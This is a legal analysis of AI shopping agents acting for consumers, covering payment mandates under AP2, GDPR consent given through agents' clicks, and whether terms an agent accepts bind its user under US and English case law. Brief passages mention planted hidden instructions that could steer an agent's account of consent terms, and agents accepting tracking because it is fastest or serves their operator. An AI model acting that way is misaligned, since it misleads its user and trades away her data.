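European law is also developing a way to prove a mandate online. Under the EU's revised digital identity regulation (eIDAS 2), member states are due to offer citizens a digital wallet for official proofs. The wallet can hold *attestations*, signed electronic statements that others can check. Rida's example is "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y". An attestation could also state how long the power lasts and which acts it covers. Nobody may refuse an attestation merely because it is electronic, and the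 most trusted kinds have the same legal effect as paper.

A business that has checked such a statement cannot reasonably believe that the agent may spend €400. However, a streaming service may never ask for one. Rida expects the duty to accept wallets to apply gradually, in sectors where the law requires strong identification, such as banking and telecoms. The attestation's meaning also depends on whether X is a legal person. If X is the operating company, the attestation records something close to an ordinary mandate. If X is the software, it shows which program Y allowed to buy, but not that anyone accepted a duty to Y.

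### Payment records and what they prove

Payment companies are building similar records. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords, announced in April that it would draw on AP2 and a Mastercard design called Verifiable Intent. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a "mandate" is a signed file that records what the user has approved. A user who is present approves the final basket. A user who wants the agent to buy something later approves limits in advance:

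1. The agent repeats back what it understands it should buy, such as a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100.
2. A part of the system that does not use an AI model shows the user the limits. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and this produces a signed "open" mandate.
3. The agent finds a matching offer and signs a "closed" mandate for that one purchase with its own digital key.
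4. The shop checks the purchase against the limits and returns a signed receipt.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that outsiders can trick any AI agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires the shop's check to work even when the agent misbehaves. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request can also make the user come back and confirm.

In a dispute, the mandate and the receipt are good evidence of what the user approved and what the shop offered. If Ana had approved one free trial and her agent bought an annual plan, they would show the mismatch. They are much weaker evidence on the arbitration clause, because the limits that AP2 defines concern shops, items, amounts, budgets, payment methods and dates, not legal terms. Others can define new types of limit, so a "no arbitration" limit is possible. But a shop must treat any limit it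 does not recognise as failed, so shops that could not read this one would have to reject the order or bring the user back.

The terms themselves are also outside the record. AP2 works with a shopping standard called the Universal Commerce Protocol, whose *Schema Reference* (2026) requires each checkout to include links for the platform to display, such as those to the privacy policy and terms of service. The signed checkout can show that a link was there, but it does not by itself preserve the linked text or prove that anyone read it.

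The signature may not be the user's, because AP2 lets the operating company sign after its own app has obtained the user's approval. The shop may then have only the company's word that Ana agreed, which is poor evidence if Ana's dispute is with the company. The protocol also does not specify how others should use these records to resolve a dispute, including who should bear the loss.

Card payments have a similar gap, because merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo, the body that sets technical standards for payment cards, is developing a framework to give them access to that information. Once orders include the limits on an agent's authority, businesses can no longer object that the user's instructions were private.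 A business that could have asked for a record of the authorization and did not may also struggle to show that its belief that the agent had authority was reasonable.

The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Buyer Consent Extension* (2026) records whether permission for uses of personal data, such as marketing or sale, is on or off, and whether that setting is the business's default or the buyer's decision. The platform acting for the buyer may mark a setting as the buyer's only if it reflects a preference the buyer stated. Otherwise it must return the default unchanged or send no answer. Ana's agent could not present its own guess as her decision, but it could apply a general preference she had stated earlier, such as not wanting any company to sell her data. The protocol does not define what counts as a stated preference, so the platform decides.

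## The view that consent must be the person's own

Ana's agent reaches a cookie banner where the streaming service asks to track her for advertising. She has told the agent nothing about cookies. If it clicks "Accept all", the click counts as hers under the tool view. Under the authorization view, that depends on whether her instruction covered the click or the service could reasonably think it did. Under a third view, only Ana's own decision to allow the tracking counts, and she made none.

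Contract law enforces agreements partly to protect the other side, which may have shipped goods or turned away other buyers. A business that asks to track a visitor has usually done neither. If her agreement turns out to be invalid, the business loses the use of data that it needed her permission to collect. On this view, there is therefore much less reason to protect the business through apparent authority.

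Some decisions also matter because a particular person makes them. Someone who holds a power of attorney generally cannot vote in the other person's place or make a will for them. European law comes close to treating consent to the use of personal data the same way. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data as a separate right and lists "the consent of the person concerned" as one ground for using it.

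### What the GDPR requires

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", which the person makes by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The *data subject* is the person the data describes. Article 7 adds four rules:

- The business must be able to prove that the person consented.
- If it asks in a document that also covers other matters, it must set the request apart in clear language.
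- The person may withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting.
- Consent is doubtful if the business makes a service conditional on a use of data that the service does not need.

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, requires a site to get consent before it stores or reads information, such as cookies, on someone's device. Exceptions include cookies that a requested service cannot work without. The consent must meet the GDPR's standard, so Ana's answer to the cookie banner has to satisfy every condition above.

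The GDPR does not explicitly require people to give consent personally. It provides for someone else to consent in one case, requiring a parent to give or authorize consent when an online service addresses young children. One can read this as the only exception or as a sign that the legislature did not object to representatives. The Data Governance Act, an EU statute of 2022, is similarly ambiguous. Its draft preamble ruled out delegating GDPR rights to a data cooperative, an organisation that helps its members decide how others use their data. The final preamble only calls the rights personal and bars people from waiving them, which appears to leave more room for help.

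### Whether an agent's click can meet the conditions

Much depends on whether Ana said nothing beforehand, gave a standing instruction such as "always accept cookies", or saw this banner and gave the agent her answer to pass on.

| Condition | Ana said nothing | "Always accept cookies" | Ana answered this request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely given | No, she made no choice | Yes, if she could refuse without losing the service | Yes, on the same condition |
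| Specific | No | No, it covers companies and purposes she has never heard of | Yes, if she could answer purpose by purpose |
| Informed | No | No | Yes, if the agent described the request accurately |
| Unambiguous | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Easy to withdraw | Only if she learns of it | Only if she knows which sites relied on it | Yes |

The leading case on the word *unambiguous* is Planet49. In 2013 the company ran an online lottery with two boxes below the entry form. The first, which visitors had to tick themselves, let sponsors contact them with offers. The second, already ticked, let Planet49 place cookies that tracked their browsing for advertising. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in October 2019 that consent requires active behaviour. Leaving a tick in place does not show agreement, because the visitor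 may not have read the text beside the box or even noticed it.

An agent that accepts cookies without instructions resembles the pre-ticked box in Planet49. Tracking goes ahead unless the person steps in, and nobody can tell from the result whether she agreed. The Court's 2020 decision on Orange România concerned a telecoms company whose sales staff ticked a consent box before customers signed their contracts. The Court held that such a contract could not prove consent. Both companies ticked the box in their own interest, whereas Ana chose the agent to work for her, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a loyal helper's tick shows only what the helper thinks the person wants, unless she has told the helper.

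Planet49 also helps explain the requirement that consent be *specific*. The Court held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies, so it is hard to see how "start a free trial" could be consent to tracking. Tufts University's *Consent and Consent Theater* describes a related case, in which the dating app Grindr was fined after making users accept its whole privacy policy at once. Contract law is less strict, so a single click by Ana's agent could form a contract without being valid consent to the tracking described in it.

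Users could in theory write instructions detailed enough to be specific, but the privacy blogger ava doubts that many would. They would have to decide in advance whether to treat a blog differently from a shop, or a banner listing 4 partners differently from one listing 1,500, with little idea of what might happen to the data.

An agent could help most with the condition that consent be *informed*. Under 2020 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, people should know at least who wants their data, for which purposes, what kind of data it is and that they can withdraw consent. Planet49 adds how long the cookies last and whether other companies can read them. Few people will look all of this up for a free trial, but software can do so in seconds and explain what it finds in two sentences.

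The person would then be relying on the agent's explanation. Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent may give a confident account that encourages people to trust it too readily. They also list hidden instructions planted in content among the threats to agents, so a site seeking consent could try to influence the explanation. In agency law, courts often treat a principal as knowing what her agent knows. The GDPR gives little support for treating the person as informed on that basis, because it requires the business to inform the person.

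Consent must also be *freely given*. Agents may have an advantage here, since a banner's repeated requests can wear down a person but not a program. However, an agent designed to finish errands quickly may accept because that is the fastest option. The company operating the agent may also gain from acceptance. For example, many websites carry Meta's tracking tools, so Muse could encounter a banner where accepting would benefit Meta.

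The main obstacle to withdrawing consent is that the person may not know it was given. The streaming service can offer a button to withdraw consent in one click, which satisfies Article 7, but Ana will not press it if she doesn't know that her agent agreed to anything. An agent that visits hundreds of sites for her would need to keep a list of what it agreed to.

For health data, religious beliefs and other sensitive categories, the GDPR requires *explicit* consent unless another exception applies. The EDPB suggests an express statement, such as a signed document or a second confirmation by text message. An agent acting on a guess falls even further short of this standard than of the one for ordinary consent.

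### Who bears the risk of an invalid click

The business must prove consent. Its records will show a click from Ana's account or device, which until recently was fair evidence that she had clicked. As more people use agents, such a record will be weaker evidence. Detailed logs of what the user told the agent would help, but Jenkins and colleagues warn that logs kept for accountability can become a form of surveillance.

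This may seem unfair to a business that could not have known about the agent. EU law still treats the consent as invalid, but it limits when the business can be fined. In a 2023 case about the property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice held that regulators may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A streaming service that had no way to detect Ana's agent would have a good defence against a fine, but it would still have to stop using the data once it learned about the agent.

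### Consent through settings

The preamble to the GDPR accepts that people can consent by "choosing technical settings", so consent does not require a click on every site. But in 2010 the EDPB's predecessor concluded that a browser accepting all cookies by default does not count as consent, because the user has done nothing. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines allow consent through browser settings if the settings are separate for each purpose and name the companies that will use the data.

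The Board wrote this before consumer AI agents existed, so its position on them has to be inferred. An agent's preference menu is a kind of setting, so the same test would presumably apply. The instruction "Always accept cookies" would fail it, while "Let this newspaper measure its audience" might pass, although few people would bother to write that.

Germany has gone furthest in turning consent settings into a regulated service. Its law on privacy in digital services provides for consent-management services, which store a user's cookie choices and pass them on to websites. A regulation setting out the details took effect in April 2025, and that October the federal data protection commissioner recognised the first service, Consenter. The user answers a site's request on the first visit, and the service repeats that answer on later visits, so it passes on a decision the user has already made.

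A service can obtain recognition only if it has no economic interest in people's consent and is independent of companies that have one. Many operating companies could not meet this condition, especially those that sell advertising. The scheme is weak in practice because websites may choose whether to take part, and a site that earns money from tracking has little reason to make refusal easier.

### Proof that the person understood

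In the United States, the argument for personal consent is at present mainly a proposal for reform. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (2026), the law professor Brett Frischmann and the computer scientist Sarah Rajtmajer argue that the "moral magic" of consent, its power to make acceptable what would otherwise be wrong, is an illusion in privacy law. In their view, the surveillance economy rests on "countless legal lies" because current mechanisms change legal relationships without anyone actually consenting.

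Frischmann and Rajtmajer want the law to take consent literally, while other scholars give up on it or tolerate it as a useful fiction. Under their standard of *demonstrably informed consent*, whoever designs the request must produce reliable evidence that the person understood the terms that matter, so notice followed by a click would no longer be enough. They argue that this is affordable because companies already test comprehension in online ethics courses, where an employee must answer questions before moving on. They report two experiments and identify five settings in which the case for the standard is strong. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), which Frischmann and Rajtmajer co-wrote, tests the idea in a randomized experiment. It aims to improve on the usual design, a single click at the end of a long and opaque document.

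An AI agent could easily defeat such a test by reading the policy and answering every question correctly, so the answers would not show that Ana understood the terms. To find out what she understood, the business would need a check that only she could complete, which would remove most of the convenience of using an agent. Supporters of the standard could accept that inconvenience for a few serious decisions, such as the sale of medical data, but hardly for every cookie banner.

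Existing American law already adopts part of this view. The CCPA defines consent in nearly the same words as the GDPR and lists who may give it: the consumer, a legal guardian, a conservator or someone with power of attorney. The list does not include software. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent under the Act, nor does agreement obtained through a manipulative design. These rules matter less than they would in Europe because the CCPA requires consent in fewer situations.

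### Objecting by automated means

Article 21(5) of the GDPR is the clearest evidence that a machine may express some of a person's choices. Since 2018, it has allowed people who use online services to exercise their right to object "by automated means using technical specifications".

A standard signal works best for objecting to direct marketing. Article 21(2) of the GDPR gives everyone an absolute right to object to the use of their data for this purpose, including related profiling. They need no reasons, and the business must stop. Objections to most other uses fall under Article 21(1), which requires grounds relating to the person's "particular situation" and lets the business continue if it has compelling reasons. A standard signal cannot state these personal grounds, and an AI agent could do so only if the user had told it something about her situation.

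In 2023 the Berlin Regional Court applied the provision to a browser signal. LinkedIn had told its users that it did not respond to Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks sites not to follow the user. The court barred LinkedIn from saying so, in a case brought by the same consumer federation that sued Planet49. The judges reasoned that an objection sent by such a signal can be effective, and that the statement misled people into thinking it was not. The ruling comes from a court of first instance, but it gives Ana a respectable argument that a business must honour an objection her agent sends for her.

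### The proposed Article 88b

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this idea to cookie banners in its Digital Omnibus amendments. Under a new Article 88b of the GDPR, websites would have to let people give or refuse consent, and object to direct marketing, through automated, machine-readable signals, and would have to respect those choices. Websites would have two years to prepare, and browser makers, except smaller ones, would have four years to build the necessary settings. Media companies would be exempt, to protect the funding of journalism.

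The draft lets a machine give consent only if the GDPR's ordinary conditions for consent are met, but its clause on refusing and objecting has no such proviso. The preamble lists browser settings, the EU's digital identity wallet and "any other adequate means" as possible tools, and the last phrase is broad enough to include an AI agent that passes on its user's choices.

The Commission's draft divided opinion, though not simply between privacy groups and industry:

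- EDPB and EDPS (2026), the Board and the supervisor for the EU's own institutions, strongly supported the aim of reducing consent fatigue, including by machine-readable signals.
- BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, welcomed a central way for people to receive information and give consent.
- EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, supported signals under strict conditions but wanted the rules to stay in ePrivacy law.
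- Lewiatan (2026), a Polish business confederation, published a joint position of business chambers that called browser-level consent "legally inconsistent" and asked for the article's deletion.

The legal objection concerned whether consent would be specific and informed. *Questions for the Digital Omnibus*, a list put to the Commission for a technical workshop, asks how one central browser setting could give people specific and informed choices across the whole web. According to CADE's *noyb says EU Council move could keep cookie banners in Digital Omnibus*, the privacy organisation noyb replied that the draft still let users consent to particular websites and purposes. Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied* that in September 2026, 19 groups proposed making signals binding for each company and each purpose. That would address the concern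 about specificity but bring back some of the complexity that the signal was meant to remove.

The opponents of Article 88b are ahead for now. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on October 21, 2026 the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position that deletes the article. Germany and France had opposed the signal, warning of harm to the European economy, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The cookie rules would stay in the ePrivacy Directive. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two improvements the governments would make to banners. People could refuse with one click, and a site would have to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. None of this is law, and the European Parliament, which expects to settle its own position in February 2027, could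 still try to restore the article.

### Why a machine's "no" is easier to accept than its "yes"

The tool view treats both answers alike. The third view can explain why the law might accept one more readily than the other.

A person can refuse consent without being informed. Ana can keep her data from all 1,500 companies that want it without knowing which they are, but her agreement means little unless she knows who they are and what they plan to do. For the same reason, a general refusal is clear, but if she agrees in general terms, it is uncertain what she has agreed to.

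A wrong refusal is also usually easier to correct than a wrong acceptance. If her agent wrongly refuses, she may see less relevant advertising, but she can change the setting later. After a wrong acceptance, the data may reach many companies before she notices, and withdrawing consent later will not undo that.

The difference has limits. Websites lose income when software refuses for people who would have agreed, and some may respond with paywalls, a concern raised in the workshop questions. A new rule against repeated requests would also prolong a mistaken refusal, because the site could not ask again for four months. A refusal that protects the user is not necessarily her own choice. The Global Privacy Control, which can only signal refusal, raises that problem on a much larger scale.

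The argument also applies only where refusing preserves the person's position. Cancelling an insurance policy is a form of refusal, but it can leave her without cover.

### The objection that people do not really consent either

Critics of requiring the person's own consent ask what the requirement protects. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) observes in *Informed Consent*, an essay that first appeared about a decade earlier, that people tend to click OK on almost any request on their screens. If Ana would have accepted the banner without reading the policy, and the agent may have read it, it seems odd to give her click a legal force that the agent's click lacks.

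This argument has some force. The GDPR requires a business to present the information clearly, but it does not require the visitor to read it. Ana can therefore give valid consent without reading it, so a defender of the present law cannot argue that her click shows understanding. Frischmann and Rajtmajer can consistently insist on understanding, because they would also reject her unread click.

Evidence that people click carelessly through cookie banners doesn't justify an agent that assumes consent. GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform Where the EU Digital Omnibus Debate Stands* cites noyb's research that only 3 to 10% of users actively want tracking, while banner design pushes consent rates as high as 90%. Noyb campaigns on this issue, so its figures deserve some caution. If they are even roughly right, an agent that copied people's clicks would reproduce the effects of the design, and one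 that refused all tracking would be closer to what most people want.

Agents also change who makes the decision. People who click without reading could each still have refused, but when a million agents accept terms by default, the company that operates them has in effect decided for all their users. The company may have an interest in the answer, and the users may never learn that their consent was requested. This is a better reason to require a personal decision than any claim about how carefully people read.

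It is also unclear what an agent should try to predict. *Beyond Informed Consent* (2026), which draws on five studies from the US, the UK and the EU, argues that people's preferences about their data are unstable and depend heavily on trust and on how someone frames the question. If so, a user may have no settled preference for an agent to carry out. Still, people care about being asked, and EDRi's *Privacy Signals A Simple Guide* (2026) cites a survey in which 82% said that cookies and similar monitoring tools should need their permission.

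Some scholars want to rely less on consent. Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that American law as a whole has come to depend on consent even as doubts have grown about whether people can meaningfully give it. Bougiakiotis (2026) questions in *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law* the assumption that sharing data mainly concerns the person who shares it. If Ana's viewing habits help a company make predictions about her family, her own decision, however careful, does not protect them.

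The governments' position on the Digital Omnibus would slightly reduce the number of consent questions. It lists six purposes for which a site would not need consent, including security and measuring advertising that depends only on the page being viewed. Neither Ana nor her agent would have to answer a consent request for those purposes.

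## Does "I agree" clicked by an AI agent make a contract?

Contract law requires less of Ana than data protection law does. In the United States, though, the streaming service generally still has to show that its sign-up page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and that a click or similar act then clearly showed agreement, or *assent*. Judges developed these requirements by examining screens designed for people, and an AI agent may never look at the screen.

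### How online terms bind a person

Courts sort online terms by the way a user supposedly accepts them:

- *Clickwrap*: the user ticks a box or clicks a button whose purpose is to accept the terms.
- *Browsewrap*: a link, often at the foot of the page, leads to terms that claim to bind anyone who uses the site.
- *Sign-in wrap*: a line near a button such as "Sign up" warns that clicking it also accepts the linked terms.

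Courts routinely enforce clickwrap and usually refuse to enforce browsewrap against consumers. Most disputes concern sign-in wrap, because the result depends on the layout and wording of each page. Whether the user read the terms matters little, because courts treat her as having notice of them if a reasonably prudent internet user would have noticed them.

*Specht v. Netscape Commc'ns Corp* (2002) is an early and influential ruling from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Netscape offered a free program, SmartDownload, on a page that mentioned licence terms only below the "Download" button, where visitors had to scroll to see them. People who had clicked the button sued, alleging that the program secretly reported which files they downloaded, and Netscape invoked an arbitration clause in the licence. The court held that a prudent user would not have known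 about the terms, so clicking "Download" did not show agreement to them. Netscape also lost against a plaintiff who had downloaded the program from another company's website, which showed no licence terms at all.

Uber won the same kind of dispute in the Second Circuit's *Meyer v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017). Spencer Meyer had registered on his phone and later accused the company of price fixing. The last registration screen had a few payment options and a "Register" button. Just below was a notice that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms of service, with a bright blue, underlined link to them. Everything fitted on one uncluttered screen.

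Meyer did not remember seeing the link, but the court regarded ignoring it as his choice. He could create the account and accept the terms with one click. It also didn't matter to the court that the sentence referred to "creating" an account while the button was labeled "Register".

### Stricter rules in the Ninth Circuit

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, has become much more demanding, notably in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). A marketing company offered free samples and gift cards to people who gave their contact details. Above a large green "Continue" button, tiny grey text stated that the user agreed to terms including mandatory arbitration. The links to the terms were underlined but grey. The company failed on both requirements because the notice was barely legible and nothing explained that clicking "Continue" would count as agreement.

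The judges asked whether the notice was conspicuous to the ordinary user, "not to the expert user", and put the burden on website owners because they control the design. An owner's only alternative to showing that the notice was conspicuous is to prove that the customer actually knew about the agreement.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc* (2025), Katherine Chabolla had bought a fitness subscription at $39 for the first month, renewing at $79. She passed through three screens that mentioned the terms:

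1. The first explained that clicking "Continue" or "Sign up with Facebook" meant agreement. But this line was in small grey type below the Facebook button, where someone entering an email address had no reason to look.
2. The second had the words "By signing up you agree", but its only button was "Continue".
3. The third had the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a "Redeem now" button, with no explanation that clicking the button meant agreeing.

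ClassPass argued that anyone going through the whole process would understand what she was doing. The majority replied that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Judge Bybee dissented, counting three clear notices and three acts of agreement. He warned that minor differences between websites would now produce opposite results.

The Ninth Circuit decided *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* in April 2025. Customers paid $1 to $5 to ask an expert a question, which enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. Two saw small text that was too far from the payment button. Three others saw a line beginning "I agree" beside a box that JustAnswer had already ticked, and a button labelled "Connect now". The court found no contract because the page did not explain which act would count as agreement. It added that the result might have been different if the customers had ticked the box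 themselves. Emails and text messages sent after the sign-up did not fix the defect.

Judge Nelson wrote the court's opinion and a separate one criticising the rule he had applied. He argued that under traditional contract law, whether someone has agreed depends on what the other side could reasonably infer from their conduct, whereas his court came close to requiring "magic words". He preferred the Second Circuit's approach, under which an "I agree" line without further explanation can be enough.

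Later rulings have been hard to predict. In *Blackburn v. ClassPass* (April 2026), a California federal judge enforced the same kind of arbitration clause against another ClassPass customer who went through similar screens. He relied partly on a "Sign up" heading that Chabolla had not seen. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026) criticises judges for deciding, without any evidence about consumers, what consumers would notice, and advises businesses to use clickwrap.

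In October 2026 another judge in the same district refused to send a dispute over SuperGrok subscriptions to arbitration. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), xAI relied on terms it said the customer had accepted months earlier when he opened a free account, but the judge found the notice on the sign-up page inadequate. Goldman's *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (2026) notes that the company had already lost an earlier case about its terms. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* contrasts the two 2025 rulings with one from the Fourth Circuit, which held customers of the streaming service CuriosityStream to its arbitration clause.

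Clickwrap remains much safer for businesses. Proskauer describes *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot* (February 2026), in which an Indiana federal court enforced terms that a customer accepted on a cryptocurrency machine's screen, even though a third party was defrauding him at the time.

### The English approach

English courts ask whether the business took reasonable steps to bring its terms to the customer's attention. The leading online case is *Parker-Grennan v Camelot*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2024. Ms Parker-Grennan played an instant-win game on the National Lottery website, and the animations appeared to show that she had won £1 million. The operator blamed a computer fault and offered £10, relying on a term that determined which displayed amount counted.

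She had ticked a box and clicked "confirm" to accept the terms when she opened her account. Covington's *1st appellate ruling on digital terms sets tone for disputes* (2024) adds that, according to the operator, she ticked again when it updated them. She could read the terms through links and drop-down menus, and the court held that this was enough. Reed Smith (2024) concludes that clickwrap will usually work for ordinary terms, but that a business may have to do more to point out unusual or especially onerous ones. New Law Journal's *Lottery appeal dismissed but may spin consumer rethink* (2024) reports that one judge was uneasy enough to suggest that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, look at consumer law.

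English courts pay more attention to what a term contains. They require a more prominent warning for a surprising clause, whereas American courts mostly ask whether the user could see that there were terms at all.

### What an agent sees on the page

Some AI agents work from screenshots, some read the page's code, and some do both. A pale grey line is easy to miss in a screenshot but is ordinary text in the code. An agent reading the code of the page in *Berman* would have found the words about mandatory arbitration as easily as the offer of free samples. On Netscape's page, it would have found the mention of the licence without scrolling. But an agent that reads only the code could miss something obvious to a person, such as a warning inside an image.

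An agent can also open the link and read every clause, which people hardly ever do. *Anumati* describes an acceptance system its author built for a consumer technology company, where half of all users spent less than four seconds on the screen.

If courts asked what the software received, almost any text on a page would count as notice, and Netscape and the marketing company in *Berman* would both have had a much better case. Courts could instead keep asking what a person would have noticed, which would give the same result whether a person or an agent clicked. That standard seems better wherever a page is built for people. Businesses write clear notices partly because unclear ones fail, and they would have less reason to do so if they could count on software to find the small print. They could even put terms in the code, where no person would see them.

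The human standard is little help when an agent orders without a web page, for instance through a direct connection to a shop's computers. A court could then ask whether the shop supplied its terms in a form the agent could read and pass on. If the shop sent no terms, the customer would be in much the same position as the man who got Netscape's program from another company's website.

### Whether the user knows what the agent has read

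Suppose the notice on the streaming service's page is too faint for a person to see, but Ana's agent has read all the terms. The service could argue that it did not need to give conspicuous notice because Ana actually knew of the agreement through her agent.

Under the *imputed knowledge* rule in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, courts treat a principal as having notice of facts that her agent knows or has reason to know, if those facts matter to the agent's work for her. The rule applies even if the agent never tells her. Without it, people could avoid having notice of unfavorable facts by sending someone else to handle the paperwork.

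There are good reasons not to extend the rule to Ana's agent. The rule is based on a legal agent's duty to tell the principal what she needs to know, and software owes Ana no such duty. It is also unclear what would count as software knowing something. For example, an agent may load a page with 200 lines of text and use only the two that help it find the button.

Imputing an agent's knowledge to its user would also work against the purpose of the Ninth Circuit's rulings. Chabolla escaped the arbitration clause because ClassPass had designed its screens badly. If she had used an agent that read everything, ClassPass could have relied on the agent's careful reading to enforce the clause, and she would have lost the right to sue in court.

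If the agent has told its user about the terms, she knows about them herself and imputation is unnecessary. The argument for imputation is weaker if the agent worked against her, because the Restatement makes an exception for an agent who acts adversely to the principal. A streaming service that had paid the company operating the agent for sign-ups would therefore find it harder to rely on what the software had read.

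### Which act is the acceptance

In an ordinary online purchase, the customer sees the terms and accepts them within seconds. When an agent makes the purchase, these events can be weeks apart. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) lists acts that a court might treat as acceptance, including the user's original instruction, a standing setting, a confirmation in the chat, the agent's click and the approval of the payment.

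Ana's instruction is a poor candidate for agreement to the service's terms. She had not seen them when she asked for a free trial, and if she had left the choice of service to the agent, nobody would have known whose terms would apply. In *Chabolla*, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a click on one screen as agreement to a notice that appeared on the next, and Ana gave her instruction before any notice had appeared.

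Payment approval has a similar weakness, since a wallet that displays only the item and total gives her no notice of the terms.

The agent's click comes at the right time, since the terms are available to read and the service can record which version applied. But the click is Ana's only if the law attributes it to her, as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act suggests, or if it falls within the authority she gave. Her instruction would then make the agent's act hers, and the click would accept the terms. Courts already analyse contracts made through human assistants this way, so they will probably analyse Ana's the same way.

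Patel argues that this does not always settle whether the user agreed to the specific terms. An agent told to book a flight may choose between airlines with different refund rules and arbitration clauses, and the user may have authorized the booking without thinking about the legal terms. The more freedom the agent has, the harder it is to say that the user agreed to them.

### Arguments for and against enforcement

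The main argument for holding users to terms accepted by their agents is that the business has done everything the law normally requires by displaying a clear notice and receiving a click. Under *Meyer*, a customer who ignores the link to the terms takes the risk of what they say, and it is hard to see why a customer should be better off because her software ignored the link. Standard terms also include information customers need, such as what they are paying for and when they can cancel.

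Opponents can reply that the rule on notice assumes someone was there to notice. The court in *Meyer* described a man who had the link in front of him and chose not to read the terms, but Ana had no link in front of her and so made no such choice. The Ninth Circuit also requires a page to explain the legal significance of clicking, a requirement that makes little sense if the explanation reaches only a program.

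It also matters who can prevent the problem. The service can ask the customer to confirm personally when it detects an agent, and the company operating the agent can make it stop and ask. Ana can do less because she doesn't know which terms her agent will encounter. This is a good reason to put some duties on the companies, but a weaker reason to release Ana from every contract, since many of the terms will be harmless and she did want the trial.

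The most sensible compromise seems to be holding the person the agent serves to clear and ordinary terms but applying stricter rules to surprising ones. The English cases already tend toward this approach, and American courts could reach a similar result by reading the agent's authority narrowly.

### Terms that a court can still strike out

Even if a contract exists, an American court may refuse to enforce unfair parts of it under the doctrine of *unconscionability*. California and many other states generally require both an unfair process, such as a take-it-or-leave-it form, and unfair content, such as a clause that makes the customer pay excessive costs. A strong showing of one can make up for a weaker showing of the other.

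Patel expects an agent's involvement to strengthen the argument about process. Courts often reject such arguments because the customer could have read the terms before continuing, but that reasoning is less persuasive when she never visited the page. The terms themselves are no worse because software accepted them, though, so a fairly ordinary arbitration clause would probably survive. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court also prevented California from treating bans on class actions in such clauses as unconscionable. More extreme clauses can still be challenged. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's arbitration terms because the procedure they imposed was too one-sided.

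AI agents could make another rule more useful. The rule is in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, and only some states follow it. Under it, a standard term does not bind a customer if the business has reason to believe that she would have refused the deal had she known about the term. Businesses seldom know that much about a customer, but an agent that sends "no arbitration" with an order would give the business reason to believe she would have refused.

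European consumers have much stronger protection. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it causes a significant imbalance contrary to good faith. The directive's list of suspect terms includes some that force consumers into arbitration. In the United Kingdom, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair if the consumer's claim is for £5,000 or less. Whether Ana's agent validly accepted the clause would matter far less in Paris or London than in Ohio.

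Agents could weaken the European rules in one respect, because the directive covers only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. A business might argue that the directive does not cover a price or notice period that its system negotiated with the customer's agent. UK law covers negotiated terms too.

### The nearest decisions

No court appears to have decided whether terms accepted by an AI agent bind its user. The closest recent ruling concerns website access. According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that the person who directs an AI agent into a password-protected site is the one responsible for the access. A business could cite this to argue that the agent's click is the user's act. But entering a site is different from agreeing to its terms, and a ruling on who entered does not establish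 what notice the user or agent had of those terms.

Older cases about simpler software are closer on the question of notice. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company used a program to search a database of website owners every day. The database's terms appeared only after each search. The Second Circuit held that the company had accepted them by continuing to use the database, but its staff already knew the terms. In *Internet Archive v. Shell* (2007), a program that copies web pages for a public archive had copied a site whose terms required payment for copying. The Archive argued that no human had seen them. A federal court in Colorado let the contract claim go ahead at an early stage, but the parties settled before the court decided whether the Archive could be bound by terms that only its program had encountered.

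Courts have ruled differently in cases where one relative acted for another. A New Jersey court enforced Uber's arbitration clause against a mother whose daughter may have clicked for her. Law360's *Uber Text Doesn't Bind Guest Rider To Arbitrate, DC Circ. Says* reports that a federal appeals court let an injured passenger sue because his wife had ordered the ride and he had never opened an account or agreed to the terms. Ana is more like the mother, because she wanted an account in her own name.

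### Records of acceptance

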